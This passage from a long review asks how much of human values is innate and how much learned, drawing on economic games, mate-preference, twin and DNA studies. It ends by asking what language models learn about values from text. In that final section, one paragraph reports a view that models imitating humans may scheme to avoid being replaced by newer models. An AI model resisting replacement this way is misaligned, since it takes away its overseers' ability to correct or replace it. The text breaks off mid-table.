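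The researchers conclude that fairness towards strangers depends on norms that spread as societies grew, as well as on innate psychology. I think the word "strangers" matters, because we learn little from the games about how people treat those they know. The researchers explain in an essay for the website Evonomics that people in small societies who make low offers are favouring their families and local networks over unknown others. How people play also depends on what they think they are doing. Orma herders in Kenya named one of the games after the *harambee*, a collection for a local road or school, and contributed generously. Michael Gurven and Jeffrey Winking found in 2008 that the way Tsimane' villagers played poorly predicted how much they shared or helped in daily life.

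Societies also differed less than their averages suggest. In the first round, a proposer's group accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers. Most of the variation was between members of the same group, and age, sex, wealth and schooling explained very little of this within-group variation. Culture may be a large part of why the Machiguenga offer less on average than the people of Lamalera, but that doesn't mean it explains why one Machiguenga farmer offers less than another.

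### When children begin to differ

If children learn local norms of fairness, children from different societies should become less alike as they grow up. Peter Blake and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 866 pairs of children, aged 4 to 15, in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or pull a handle so that neither child got any.

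In all seven societies studied, children eventually refused divisions that gave the other child more, though the age at which they began to do so varied. Only in Canada, the United States and Uganda did older children also refuse divisions that gave themselves more. Resentment of getting less therefore seems more likely to be partly innate, while refusing a larger share seems to depend more on upbringing. The resentment is also easier to explain, because a child who already dislikes losing out only has to notice what someone else has.

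Bailey House and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2013 among 326 children and 120 adults in six societies, including Aka foragers in central Africa and city dwellers in Los Angeles. When sharing meant giving something up, children in all six societies shared less as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged, and children's choices moved towards those of local adults. When children could share without giving anything up, they became more generous with age and the societies hardly differed.

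The timing fits transmission well, but an evolved mechanism could also take years to mature and then respond to local conditions. House and colleagues addressed this in a 2020 study of eight societies. Adults' choices matched what other people in their society considered right. Children watched films of an adult who said that one choice was good and another bad, and from middle childhood they became more likely to follow that advice. Children in different societies began to share differently at about that age. Since the researchers supplied the norm, the experiment shows that children adjust their behaviour to what adults approve of, but following advice in one game does not show that they have acquired a lasting value.

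### What people want in a partner

Early research on mate preferences found similar sex differences across societies. In 1989 Buss reported on more than 10,000 people in 37 samples from 33 countries. Women cared significantly more than men about a partner's financial prospects in 36 of the samples. Men cared more than women about good looks in all 37, though not significantly in three. On average, men wanted a wife 2.7 years younger than themselves and women wanted a husband 3.4 years older.

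Some of the gaps between the sexes were large. On a scale from 0 to 3, American women rated the importance of good financial prospects in a mate at 1.96, and American men rated it at 1.08. The gap for looks was half as big, with men at 2.11 and women at 1.67. Both sexes ranked kindness and intelligence above financial prospects and looks.

Buss explains these differences by their effect on reproduction. Pregnancy and breastfeeding take a lot of time and energy, so women who chose partners able to provide for them would have raised more children. Women's fertility falls earlier than men's, so men attracted to signs of youth would have had more children.

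Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood proposed a different explanation in 1999. In most societies men control more of the money, so a woman who can't earn much benefits from marrying someone who can, while a man gains more from a wife who runs the household. They predicted that men and women would want more similar things in a partner where women had more power, and they tested this on Buss's data with a United Nations index of women's economic and political position. The correlation between equality and the size of the sex difference was about −0.7 for age and, on one of two measures, about −0.4 for earning capacity. They found no reliable link for good looks.

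Later work is divided. Zentner and Mitura (2012), in *Stepping out of the caveman's shadow*, surveyed 3,177 people in ten countries and reanalysed data on 31 countries from Buss's study. In both datasets, sex differences in preferences that supposedly evolved were smaller where the sexes were more equal. David Schmitt, in his critique *When the difference is in the details*, argues that the result depends on the preference. The sex difference in how much people value good looks is usually unrelated to equality, as Eagly and Wood themselves had found.

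The largest replication so far, by Kathryn Walter and colleagues in 2020, covered 14,399 people in 45 countries. Women still cared more about financial prospects and men more about looks, and men preferred younger partners and women older ones. In more equal countries, men and women had partners closer to their own age, but equality didn't reliably predict the other sex differences. This is a problem for Eagly and Wood, whose account predicts most clearly that the difference over financial prospects should shrink as equality rises.

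Even if their prediction had held up, it wouldn't have ruled out an evolved mechanism. Selection could have favoured women who wanted a provider *when they couldn't provide for themselves*, which would produce the same pattern as rational choice within social roles. Studying women who expect to earn a lot is one way to separate the explanations. In 1992 Michael Wiederman and Elizabeth Allgeier found that such women in the United States cared about a partner's prospects at least as much as other women did. That counts against an explanation based on need alone, whether evolved or learned, but the women may also have wanted partners like themselves.

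Evoked culture can be used to explain any result unless researchers say in advance which condition should matter, as Steven Gangestad and Buss did in 1993 when they proposed that people value looks more where parasites are common, because looks are a sign of health. Walter and colleagues found no reliable effect of disease on mate preferences across their 45 countries. A related theory holds that people evolved to become more hostile to outsiders where infection is a greater danger. *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a failed prediction of that theory. It also gives a reason to doubt the theory's logic, since someone who avoids foreigners can still catch their diseases from a neighbour who doesn't. The theory might still hold if people respond only to years of exposure, but its defenders would need to show that they do.

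The rest of Buss's case is still fairly strong. Differences in preferences that have the same direction in dozens of countries, and that change little with women's status, are harder to explain by social roles alone. But even when the direction of a difference is consistent across countries, experience can still determine a lot, including what counts as wealth and which faces and bodies people find beautiful.

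### Accidents and harmonies

Societies also differ in how much intentions affect moral judgments, which many researchers did not expect. Most people in Western countries blame someone much less for an accident than for doing the same thing on purpose. In 2016 Clark Barrett and colleagues asked people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale, to judge stories about acts such as theft and poisoning. People in every society took intentions or excuses into account to some extent, but how much they did so varied a lot. Intention made a large difference in Los Angeles and very little on Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

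Yasawans consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking. Rita McNamara and colleagues reported in 2019 that Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm, but that the order reversed if the researchers first got them to think about people's thoughts. Yasawans can evidently consider intentions and tell an accident from a deliberate act, but custom affects how much intentions count. Mikhail's universal moral grammar, which analyses every act by its goals and side effects, could accommodate this only if culture sets how much each part of the analysis matters.

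Musical taste gives a cleaner test, because harmony solves no obvious problem of living together. Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant (consonant) and others harsh (dissonant), and theorists since Pythagoras have tried to explain the difference by simple ratios between frequencies. In a 2016 study, Josh McDermott and colleagues played both kinds of chord to the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whose own music doesn't use harmony. The Tsimane' rated them as equally pleasant. Residents of Bolivian towns and cities preferred consonant chords, but less strongly than Americans did.

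The researchers checked whether the Tsimane' had misunderstood the task or couldn't hear the difference between the chords. The Tsimane' could tell the chords apart, and they liked laughter more than gasps, which suggests they understood the task. They also disliked acoustic roughness, the rapid beating between very close frequencies, about as much as Americans did. The dislike of roughness could therefore be innate, while the liking for consonant chords seems to come from hearing music that uses them.

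### Seven kinds of cooperation

Researchers find better evidence of moral agreement when they ask broader questions. Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. In 2019 they reported finding 962 moral judgements of such behaviour, all but one of them positive. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where openly taking another person's things could be admired as a show of dominance. Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry later used software to search accounts of 256 societies and again found most of the seven kinds in most of the societies.

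Anthropologists wrote these accounts for other purposes and may have noticed the values they expected. Not every society's record mentioned all seven. But 961 of the 962 judgements were favourable, which makes it hard to believe that societies choose their morals arbitrarily.

This agreement could come from shared innate motives or from facing the same problems. Curry's theory allows for both, since in it morality is a collection of biological *and* cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. Groups that admired cowardice and betrayed their friends might have died out before anyone could describe them, whatever their members' genes.

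The seven rules are also very short compared with the values that people live by. "Divide disputed goods fairly" is compatible with offering a stranger 25 per cent or 57 per cent, and "respect property" leaves open whether someone can own land, a song or another human being. Most of a full description of a society's values may therefore consist of details that differ between societies. That supports (a), provided that people learn these details and don't draw them from an innate repertoire.

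### Values that build up over generations

A child doesn't have to invent most of those details, because earlier generations have already worked them out. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares culture to *knowledge distillation*, a technique in which engineers train one AI model on the outputs of another. In most species, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass on part of what they have learned, so each generation gets better training data than the one before.

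Pope estimates how much faster this is than genetic evolution:

1. A brain makes at least two updates per second, which comes to about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation.
2. Genetic evolution makes one update per generation.
3. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, that still amounts to about 120,000 updates' worth of information per generation.

He rounds this to 100,000 times faster. The figure is only illustrative, because he assumed the fraction of one in 10,000, and it holds only if one change to a brain is worth at least as much as one round of natural selection. It also covers everything people learn, not just values. But values can certainly change too fast for genes to be responsible. Britain was a leading slave-trading nation in the 1780s, banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law against slavery in most of its empire in 1833.

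Pope expects the immediate effects of training a model on chosen data to be fairly predictable, but he is less sure what happens when models keep learning from the outputs of earlier ones. Long-term changes in human culture are hard to predict too, because a slight bias in each generation can add up. A model may also learn the values of some societies better than others, because far more text is available from them.

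Suppose there are two norms, A and B. In each generation, 5 per cent of people whose parents held A switch to B, and 1 per cent of those whose parents held B switch to A. In the long run, the share of people who hold B is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) = 83%

whatever share held it at the start. A researcher who compared parents with their children would find that at least 95 per cent agreed, and might call the norm a pure case of transmission. Another who compared distant societies would find B in the majority everywhere and might call it innate. Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths made a similar point about language in 2007, when they showed mathematically that weak biases in learners can produce strong universals.

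The bias towards B might come from an innate reward, such as sympathy, or from B's practical advantages. If it is innate, a universal norm needs much less innate machinery than its strength suggests, which makes (b) more plausible. But a small change to the innate part could then have large effects after many generations, even if upbringing would hide the change in a single child. This counts against claim (c), that the innate details matter little.

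### Are people born to follow norms?

For norms to build up like this, children have to notice them, follow them and object when others don't. In 2011 Maciej Chudek and Henrich argued that people have an evolved *norm psychology* for this. Once groups began to punish rule-breakers, people who learned the rules quickly had an advantage, so culture selected for genes that helped people learn norms.

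Heyes disagrees. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, published online in 2023, extends her account of cognitive gadgets to how people comply with norms, enforce them and comment on them. She thinks compliance and enforcement rely largely on general processes that humans share with many other animals, such as learning from reward and punishment. Thinking explicitly about what people *ought* to do is specific to norms, but she believes children build this ability from conversation and reasoning, with adults' help.

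The two views differ on why a student would resent a classmate for cheating. On Chudek and Henrich's view, she was born ready to treat "no copying" as a rule for everybody and to be angry at those who break it. On Heyes's view, she first learned to avoid copying because it got her into trouble. She then learned from the people around her to call it unfair and to expect their support if she complained. Heyes's view assumes that less is innate, and it offers an explanation of why the student minds cheating that doesn't harm her.

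House's 2020 study is among the best evidence for the innate side. Children's responsiveness to new norms developed similarly in all eight societies it studied, despite very different upbringings, and his team took this as a sign of a universal norm psychology. Heyes can answer that adults in every society correct their children, so the similarity might come from shared experience.

The commentary *Evolved computers with culture*, which predates Heyes's article on norms, defends the more general idea that cultural learning depends on specialised evolved mechanisms. It points out that people pay attention to particular individuals, want to spread particular kinds of information and learn some things more easily than others. These patterns are real, but they don't show whether the specialisation evolved or was learned, because a child could learn whom to copy by finding out whose advice works.

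Research on apes gives Heyes some support. According to *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, there is at best weak evidence that apes in natural conditions copy the form of one another's actions, but apes raised by humans clearly do. So at least one ability that culture depends on seems to develop partly through social experience. But apes raised by humans don't acquire anything like a human culture, and Heyes accepts that people inherit unusual sociability and powers of learning.

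A better test would compare societies that raise children differently. In some, adults constantly explain and correct, while in others they mostly leave small children to watch and join in. If Heyes is right, children who receive little correction should be older when they start to object when someone breaks a rule that doesn't affect them. If norm psychology is innate, children in both kinds of society should start at about the same age and differ mainly in which rules they defend.

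## Twin and genetic studies of why people's values differ

People who grow up under the same norms still disagree about politics, religion and what they owe to strangers. Even in the ultimatum games, offers varied more within societies than between them. Behaviour geneticists try to estimate how much of this variation is associated with genetic differences, and Miller based his 2022 critique of shard theory on their results. He argued that if genes affect even abstract political and religious values, it is hard to believe that people build their values from a few crude rewards that everyone shares.

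### The twin method

Identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins hold more similar values than fraternal twins, genes are the most obvious explanation.

The standard calculation splits the variation in a trait into three parts. The first is the *heritability*, h², which is the share that goes with genetic differences. The second, c², comes from the environment that twins share, such as their parents' income. The third, e², covers everything that makes twins differ, including separate friends, illnesses and errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of the first two parts in common, while fraternal twins have half of the first and all of the second:

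r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = h²/2 + c²

If identical twins correlate 0.50 on some value and fraternal twins 0.30, the gap of 0.20 is half the heritability, so h² = 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40. That leaves 0.10 for the shared environment and 0.50 for the unshared environment and error. These figures describe differences within one population at one time, and don't mean that genes supplied 40 per cent of any particular person's value.

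Fairly small departures from the twin method's assumptions can change the heritability estimate. The method assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If such treatment had raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.45 to 0.50, the true heritability would be 0.30.

It also assumes that couples don't choose each other for the trait, which is false for politics. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which partners' political values correlated 0.58. Like-minded parents tend to carry similar genetic variants for the trait, so their fraternal twins share more than half of those variants. If the twins in the example shared 60 per cent, the heritability would be 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50 and the shared environment would account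 for nothing. The two errors bias the heritability estimate in opposite directions, and twin data alone can't show how large either one is.

Twin studies also assume that genes and upbringing vary independently. But strict parents may give a child both genes that incline her to obey and a home that rewards obedience. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that culture passed from parent to child can produce the same family resemblance as genes. To separate the two influences, researchers need families split up by adoption or fostering.

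Study design does seem to affect heritability estimates. *Heritability of personality*, a meta-analysis, found an average of 0.47 in twin studies but only 0.22 in family and adoption studies. Part of that gap may still be genetic, because some genetic effects depend on particular combinations of genes, which identical twins always share and other relatives rarely do.

### Miller's evidence

Miller's main statistic comes from *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015), which combined results on 17,804 traits from 2,748 publications. The average reported heritability was 0.49, and no trait with enough data had an average of zero. Miller added that the shared family environment typically had negligible effects. The original studies reported an average effect of 0.17, which is small but not negligible, although the simple formula gives only 0.04 when applied to the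 pooled correlations.

He also cited studies of particular values, of which political attitudes are the best studied. In 2014 Peter Hatemi and colleagues combined data on more than 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies and attributed about 40 per cent of the variation in ideology to genes. Miller also counts personality, because agreeable people value compassion more and conscientious people value order more.

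The evidence on moral values is less consistent. Kevin Smith and colleagues reported in 2017 that genes had little influence on how people answered a questionnaire on harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates later analysed two other twin samples with a model that separates people's general moral outlook from noise in the individual scales. They estimated a heritability of 49 per cent for concern with harm and fairness, and 66 per cent for concern with loyalty, authority and purity.

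An average over 17,804 traits is a poor guide to values because most of those traits are things like blood pressure, depression and body weight. Polderman and colleagues also give separate figures for groups of traits. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their correlations using the simple formula.

| Traits | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment |
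|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Height | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | about 0 |
| Social interactions | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Social values were among the least heritable of the 28 groups, and families seem to matter more for them than for most traits. The figure of 0.16 is rough because the correlation for fraternal twins comes from only 45 results, and the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.43. People's tendency to choose like-minded partners may also have lowered the figure. Even so, Miller's largest source supports his argument less for values than for human traits in general. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's concern with leaving a legacy, also treats attitudes as a possible exception to the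 usual pattern.

The samples are also narrow. About a third of the studies used American twins, while Africa, South America and Asia together supplied fewer than 6 per cent.

### Schwartz's basic values

The most direct evidence comes from studies based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He identified ten basic values, including benevolence, power, tradition and self-direction, that people in many countries recognise but rank differently. He arranged them in a circle, where people who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, and opposite values conflict. Someone who cares a lot about power, for instance, usually cares less about benevolence.

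*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most of them, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, and the unshared environment contributed to every value.

That range is wide partly because the studies are small. *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, by Knafo and Spinath, was the first study on children and covered 271 twin pairs. *Values in Middle Childhood*, by Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, covered 174 pairs of seven-year-olds. With 100 identical and 100 fraternal pairs, correlations of 0.50 and 0.30 respectively give a heritability of 0.40, plus or minus about 0.46. A study of that size can reach significance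 only if its estimate happens to be high, so a list of significant estimates will make values look more heritable than they are.

Studies that include parents can test whether families pass on values in ways other than through genes. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, asked 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and their parents, how much they resembled the people in short descriptions, such as someone who likes to be in charge and tell others what to do. Children's values resembled their parents' mainly because of shared genes, and the researchers found no evidence that parents made family members' values more alike in any other way.

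Most of the variation came from things the twins didn't share. Some of this must be noise rather than the influence of friends or teachers, because the scales had an average reliability of only about 0.7, so up to 30 per cent of the variation in scores may reflect careless or inconsistent answers.

Family effects are weak in many studies, but parents do seem to matter for some attitudes. A 2025 study by Kandler and colleagues covered 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. It measured authoritarianism, with questions about obedience and discipline, and *social dominance orientation*, a preference for some groups to rank above others. The researchers found that parents influenced their children's authoritarianism through upbringing as well as genes, but they found no such influence on social dominance orientation.

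### Does heritability rise with age?

Miller thought shard theory should predict that heritability falls with age, because if genes only set up some simple rewards before birth, experience should increasingly outweigh their influence. He pointed out that the heritability of intelligence instead rises, from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood.

Studies of values have also found more genetic influence in adults than in younger people. In a 2005 study, Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been as children. Heritability was 12 per cent for childhood and 44 per cent for adulthood, though the childhood figure depends on the men's memories. In 2009, Hatemi and colleagues found almost no genetic influence on political attitudes in adolescence, but a substantial influence among people in their early twenties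 who had left home.

Byrnes wasn't surprised by this. His example of Alice implies that people can't be drawn to the ideas that suit their innate rewards until they meet them. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a young person's attitude is a weighted average of her parents' view and her own inherited leaning, that both vary equally between people, and that they are unrelated. If *w* is the weight on her own leaning, the heritability is

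w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Heritability rises from 6 per cent with a weight of 0.2 in childhood to 50 per cent with a weight of 0.5 in adulthood. Nobody's genes or inherited leanings have changed, and the attitudes themselves may be entirely learned. Innate drives also change at puberty, so Byrnes's view does not require genes to stop acting at birth.

However, the rise is less general than Miller suggested. Across all the traits in the 2015 meta-analysis, heritability fell after adolescence. Kandler and colleagues had predicted that genes would account for more of the variation in the older groups, but they found no reliable increase for either attitude. For authoritarianism, the environment shared by twins mattered more in adulthood, which the researchers called counterintuitive. Byrnes's mechanism can explain a rise in heritability, but the best recent test on values didn't find one.

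### Evidence from DNA

Since about 2010 researchers have also been able to estimate heritability from DNA, by testing whether people with slightly more similar genomes have more similar attitudes, in large samples of unrelated people. This avoids the assumption about how people treat twins. In 2012 Daniel Benjamin and colleagues did this for economic and political preferences in Sweden, and found that common variants accounted for about half as much of the variation as twin studies suggest. Their method misses most rare variants, so the gap doesn't prove that the twin estimates are too high.

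Predicting an individual's values from DNA is much harder. In 2019 Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues studied willingness to take risks in over a million people. A *polygenic score*, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, predicted less than 2 per cent of the variation.

Genomic research on Schwartz's values has hardly begun. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) used a polygenic score for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. The score's association with people's values rose and fell in a smooth wave around Schwartz's circle of values. This suggests that some genetic influences on values come through temperament, but the study did not search for variants that affect values directly.

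Comparisons within families are stronger evidence of causation. Chance determines which half of a parent's DNA a child receives, so genetic differences between siblings can't come from their ancestry, neighbourhood or parents' education. In 2022 Laurence Howe and colleagues compared about 178,000 siblings. Genetic associations with height were only slightly weaker between siblings than in the general population, but associations with educational attainment shrank by nearly half. In 2018 Alexander Young and colleagues used a related method in Iceland and put the heritability of educational attainment at 17 per cent, whereas twin studies put it at about 40 per cent. The twin figures for political attitudes may need a similar correction, because education, though not a value, is as social a trait as many values are.

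Tobias Edwards and colleagues found in 2024 that genes still had some effect on political values within families. In an American sample of over 300 families, people with higher polygenic scores for education and cognitive performance than their siblings tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. The scores came from studies of schooling and test results, not politics. Genes that help someone do well at school may make her more likely to attend university, where she meets liberal ideas and friends. If so, her genes influence her politics without giving her an innate political preference.

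### What heritability leaves out

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that is due to genetic differences, so it can be close to zero for a trait that is entirely innate. Nearly everyone is born with two feet, and most people who have fewer lost one to an accident or disease, so almost none of the variation in the number of feet is genetic, even though genes build the feet. Similarly, if everyone had an identical innate circuit for sympathy, a twin study would attribute all the differences in sympathy to experience.

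Heritability can also change when genes don't. If a country feeds its poorest children better, differences in diet will cause less of the variation in height, so its heritability will go up.

Twin studies also can't detect the effect of a culture that all the twins grew up in. Miller included the experiences of children in the same household and culture in the shared family environment, but a study in one country measures only how its families differ. Nearly every twin in a modern Swedish sample was taught that slavery is wrong, so the study can't measure the effect of that teaching. A weak family effect is therefore compatible with the large differences between the Machiguenga and the whalers of Lamalera.

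In *Worldwide Well-Being*, Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023) simulated twins from all over the world to work out how much differences between nations matter for happiness. Studies within countries find almost no effect of the shared environment on well-being. When the simulation included differences between nations, the shared environment accounted for 16 to 23 per cent of the variation. Nobody seems to have run a similar simulation for values.

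Even a high heritability is little evidence of how genes influence a trait. Eric Turkheimer, who proposed in 2000 that all human behavioural traits are heritable, wrote in *The Heritability of Everything* (2015) that he was "ambivalent" about the big meta-analysis. He has long used divorce as an example. Identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in whether they divorce, but nobody expects to find a brain circuit for divorce. Genes affect temperament, health and looks, and these affect marriages.

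This is why Pope could agree with Miller that genes explain roughly half of the variation in values and still defend shard theory. He said the theory probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. People could inherit differences in reward strength, learning speed or curiosity, and end up with different politics.

That answers the charge that heritability refutes shard theory. It also means Pope can't count a heritability of 0.4 as evidence for the theory, since almost any theory of development is consistent with that figure. To tell these theories apart, researchers would have to trace how a genetic difference comes to affect a person's values, and see whether it works through rewards and learning or acts on something more specific.

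As evidence about mechanism, Miller cited brain-imaging studies in which genetic differences affected wiring throughout the cortex, and argued that the cortex therefore can't start out random. Byrnes answered that the studies concern large-scale connections, which he already considers innate. Similarly, engineers who build an image-recognition network decide which layers connect to which, but the connection strengths start out random and the network can't recognize images until it is trained. Brain scans can't resolve individual synapses, so Byrnes is right that the imaging results are compatible with fine wiring that starts out random, but they don't show that it does.

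### Callous-unemotional traits

Most inherited differences in values are differences of emphasis, such as caring a little more about tradition, but callous-unemotional traits are more serious. Children with these traits show little guilt or empathy and don't seem to mind upsetting others. Those with high levels are at greater risk of persistent violence and of psychopathy as adults. They usually know the rules, like the prisoners who could say which acts were wrong but didn't care much.

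In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues studied about 3,700 pairs of British seven-year-old twins, using teachers' ratings. They estimated that genes accounted for 67 per cent of the difference between the most callous children and the rest, and they found no effect of the shared environment. Antisocial behaviour was 81 per cent heritable in callous children but 30 per cent heritable in other antisocial children. A 2019 review by Ashlee Moore and colleagues put most twin-study estimates of the heritability of callous traits between 36 and 67 per cent.

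DNA evidence hasn't confirmed these figures. In 2013 Viding and colleagues used common variants to estimate the heritability of callousness in 2,930 children from the same British project, and the result was close to zero. The same method gave substantial heritability for height and cognitive ability in these children. Rare variants or combinations of genes might be responsible for callousness, or the twin estimates might be inflated, for example if teachers find identical twins hard to tell apart.

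Adoption studies help because they don't depend on twins. Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 American families who had adopted a child soon after birth. Biological mothers who reported more antisocial behaviour had children who were more callous at 27 months, even though the mothers had little or no contact with them. Conditions in the womb could explain part of this link.

The same study, published in 2016, also found an effect of upbringing. When adoptive mothers praised and encouraged their toddlers more, the children were less callous. Among children who received a great deal of praise, the link to the biological mother's behaviour largely disappeared. Rebecca Waller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by comparing identical twins. The twin who received less parental warmth tended to be more callous, and genes can't explain a difference between identical twins.

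Treatment has more modest effects. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Samantha Perlstein and colleagues found that callous children's disruptive behaviour improved about as much as other children's, but it started out worse and was still worse after treatment. Treatment had no reliable effect on callousness overall, though programmes that worked with parents reduced it by about a fifth of a standard deviation. These children's behaviour seems to be easier to change than their callousness.

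It isn't clear which part of the innate contribution differs in these children. Other people's distress may be less unpleasant for them, which would be a difference in the reward function. But the difference could also begin with attention, because a child who rarely looks at frightened faces has fewer chances to learn how her actions affect other people. Mark Dadds and colleagues found in 2006 that boys with callous traits were bad at recognising fear in faces, but did much better when told to look at the eyes. In 2015 Rachael Bedford and colleagues reported that babies who preferred following a red ball to following a face at five weeks were somewhat more callous at two and a half.

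### Which claims the differences bear on

Heritability is almost irrelevant to claim (a), that most of the information in values comes from experience. If a value follows a bell curve in the population, knowing everything relevant about a person's genes tells us

−½ log₂(1 − h²) bits

about where on the curve she falls. With a heritability of 0.5, that is half a bit. For all ten of Schwartz's values it would be at most about five bits, if the values were independent. These bits describe only how she differs from her neighbours, while (a) is mostly about what they have in common.

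The data also provide little evidence about claim (b), that the innate part is simple. Thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, probably influence any given value, but this doesn't show that the innate design is elaborate. About 12,000 variants are known to influence height, which is a single number. Just as many could affect a short reward function, since genes also build the cells that carry it out.

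The results do bear on claim (c), that the innate details matter little. Fraternal twins differ innately but have broadly similar upbringings. They usually end up ranking their values somewhat differently but can still live in the same town, which fits the weaker version of (c). Callous children are the exception. Most have ordinary parents, and they learn the same rules as everyone else, but some grow up without much concern for the people those rules protect. Unusually warm parenting seems to prevent part of this, so the outcome isn't fixed at birth, but an ordinary upbringing doesn't reliably make up for the innate difference. All of these children have human brains, so the studies cover only a narrow range of the ways an innate reward function could vary.

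## What language models learn about values from text

Callous children show that people can know what others value without caring much about it. Language models are a more extreme case, because they have no hunger and no innate pleasure in a friend's smile. But they learn from a far larger written record of human life than any person could read. If a language model can work out what people approve of, then a learner without a human reward function can get at least that part of human values from data.

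Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, a network with random starting weights learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In *post-training*, developers adjust the network with sample answers and with rewards for answers that human raters or other models prefer. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which several of the studies below use, on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears by her early teens. If a model learns certain values, that can therefore show that they are learnable from data, but not that a child gets enough data to learn them the same way.

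### What the text already contains

A bigger problem with the test is that people with innate drives wrote the text. Even if disgust at incest is partly innate, it has left traces in laws, novels and jokes. A model can learn from these that people find incest disgusting without having any innate disgust itself.

In the earlier notation, let T be the text. If a model predicts people's values well, then K(V | T) is small, meaning that the text leaves little about those values unspecified. Claim (a), that most of the information in values comes from experience, is about K(V | G), where G is the innate contribution. The two quantities can differ greatly because every author of the text had a human G, so the text reflects both G and culture.

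In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, explains that a model that has only been pretrained imitates the people who wrote its training text. Because people generally want to survive and look after their own interests, the characters the model produces tend to behave as if they did too, although the model never evolved. Dearnaley compares the model to a stage with animatronic actors, who seem to have lives to protect although the stage does not. He suspects that this imitation contributes when assistants scheme after learning that a newer model will replace them. Reinforcement learning could also encourage this behaviour, because staying switched on helps with almost any task. But a chatbot that pleads for its life is poor evidence that a learner can acquire self-preservation without evolution, since it had countless examples from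 evolved humans to copy.

Post-training complicates the test further. Most of the models in these studies had already gone through it, so their answers partly reflect what their developers chose to reward.

The test is still relevant to the argument that a general learner would fail without specialised machinery for social life. Developers don't build a cheat detector or a kin detector into a language model, so anything it can predict about cheating and kinship comes from training.

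### Predicting moral judgements

Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. But the scenarios came from published studies, so many of them might have been in the model's training data. Dillion, Liu and colleagues therefore combined 72 of the old scenarios with 72 new ones in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (2026). They asked 727 Americans, representative of the country in age, gender and ethnicity, to rate them from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Across all 144 scenarios, the correlation ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. On the new ones alone, it still ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, so memorised answers can't explain most of the agreement.

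A model's ratings can correlate perfectly with people's and still be inaccurate, though. If people rate four acts −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4, the correlation is 1, but the model is wrong by 1.5 points on average. GPT-5 had the highest correlation in the 2026 study, but its root-mean-square error was one point. The average ratings from two halves of the human sample typically differed by only 0.23 points.

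Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports similar gaps in a study led by Matthew Grizzard, which compared two OpenAI models' moral ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but were clearly off in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good acts too favourably and bad ones too harshly. One model used only nine different scores and the other used 16, whereas the human averages took 57 different values.

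In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argued that models respond to familiar wording more than to meaning. They took 30 of the 2023 scenarios, changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed a lot, and collected ratings from 374 Americans and four models. The models' correlations with people fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original scenarios to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. The table gives average ratings for three of the pairs.

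| What the person did | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Took a shortcut on the marathon course in order to win | −2.5 | −3.8 |
| Ran on the marathon course in order to win | 1.2 | −3.9 |
| Copied a classmate's answer sheet in a final exam | −2.2 | −3.8 |
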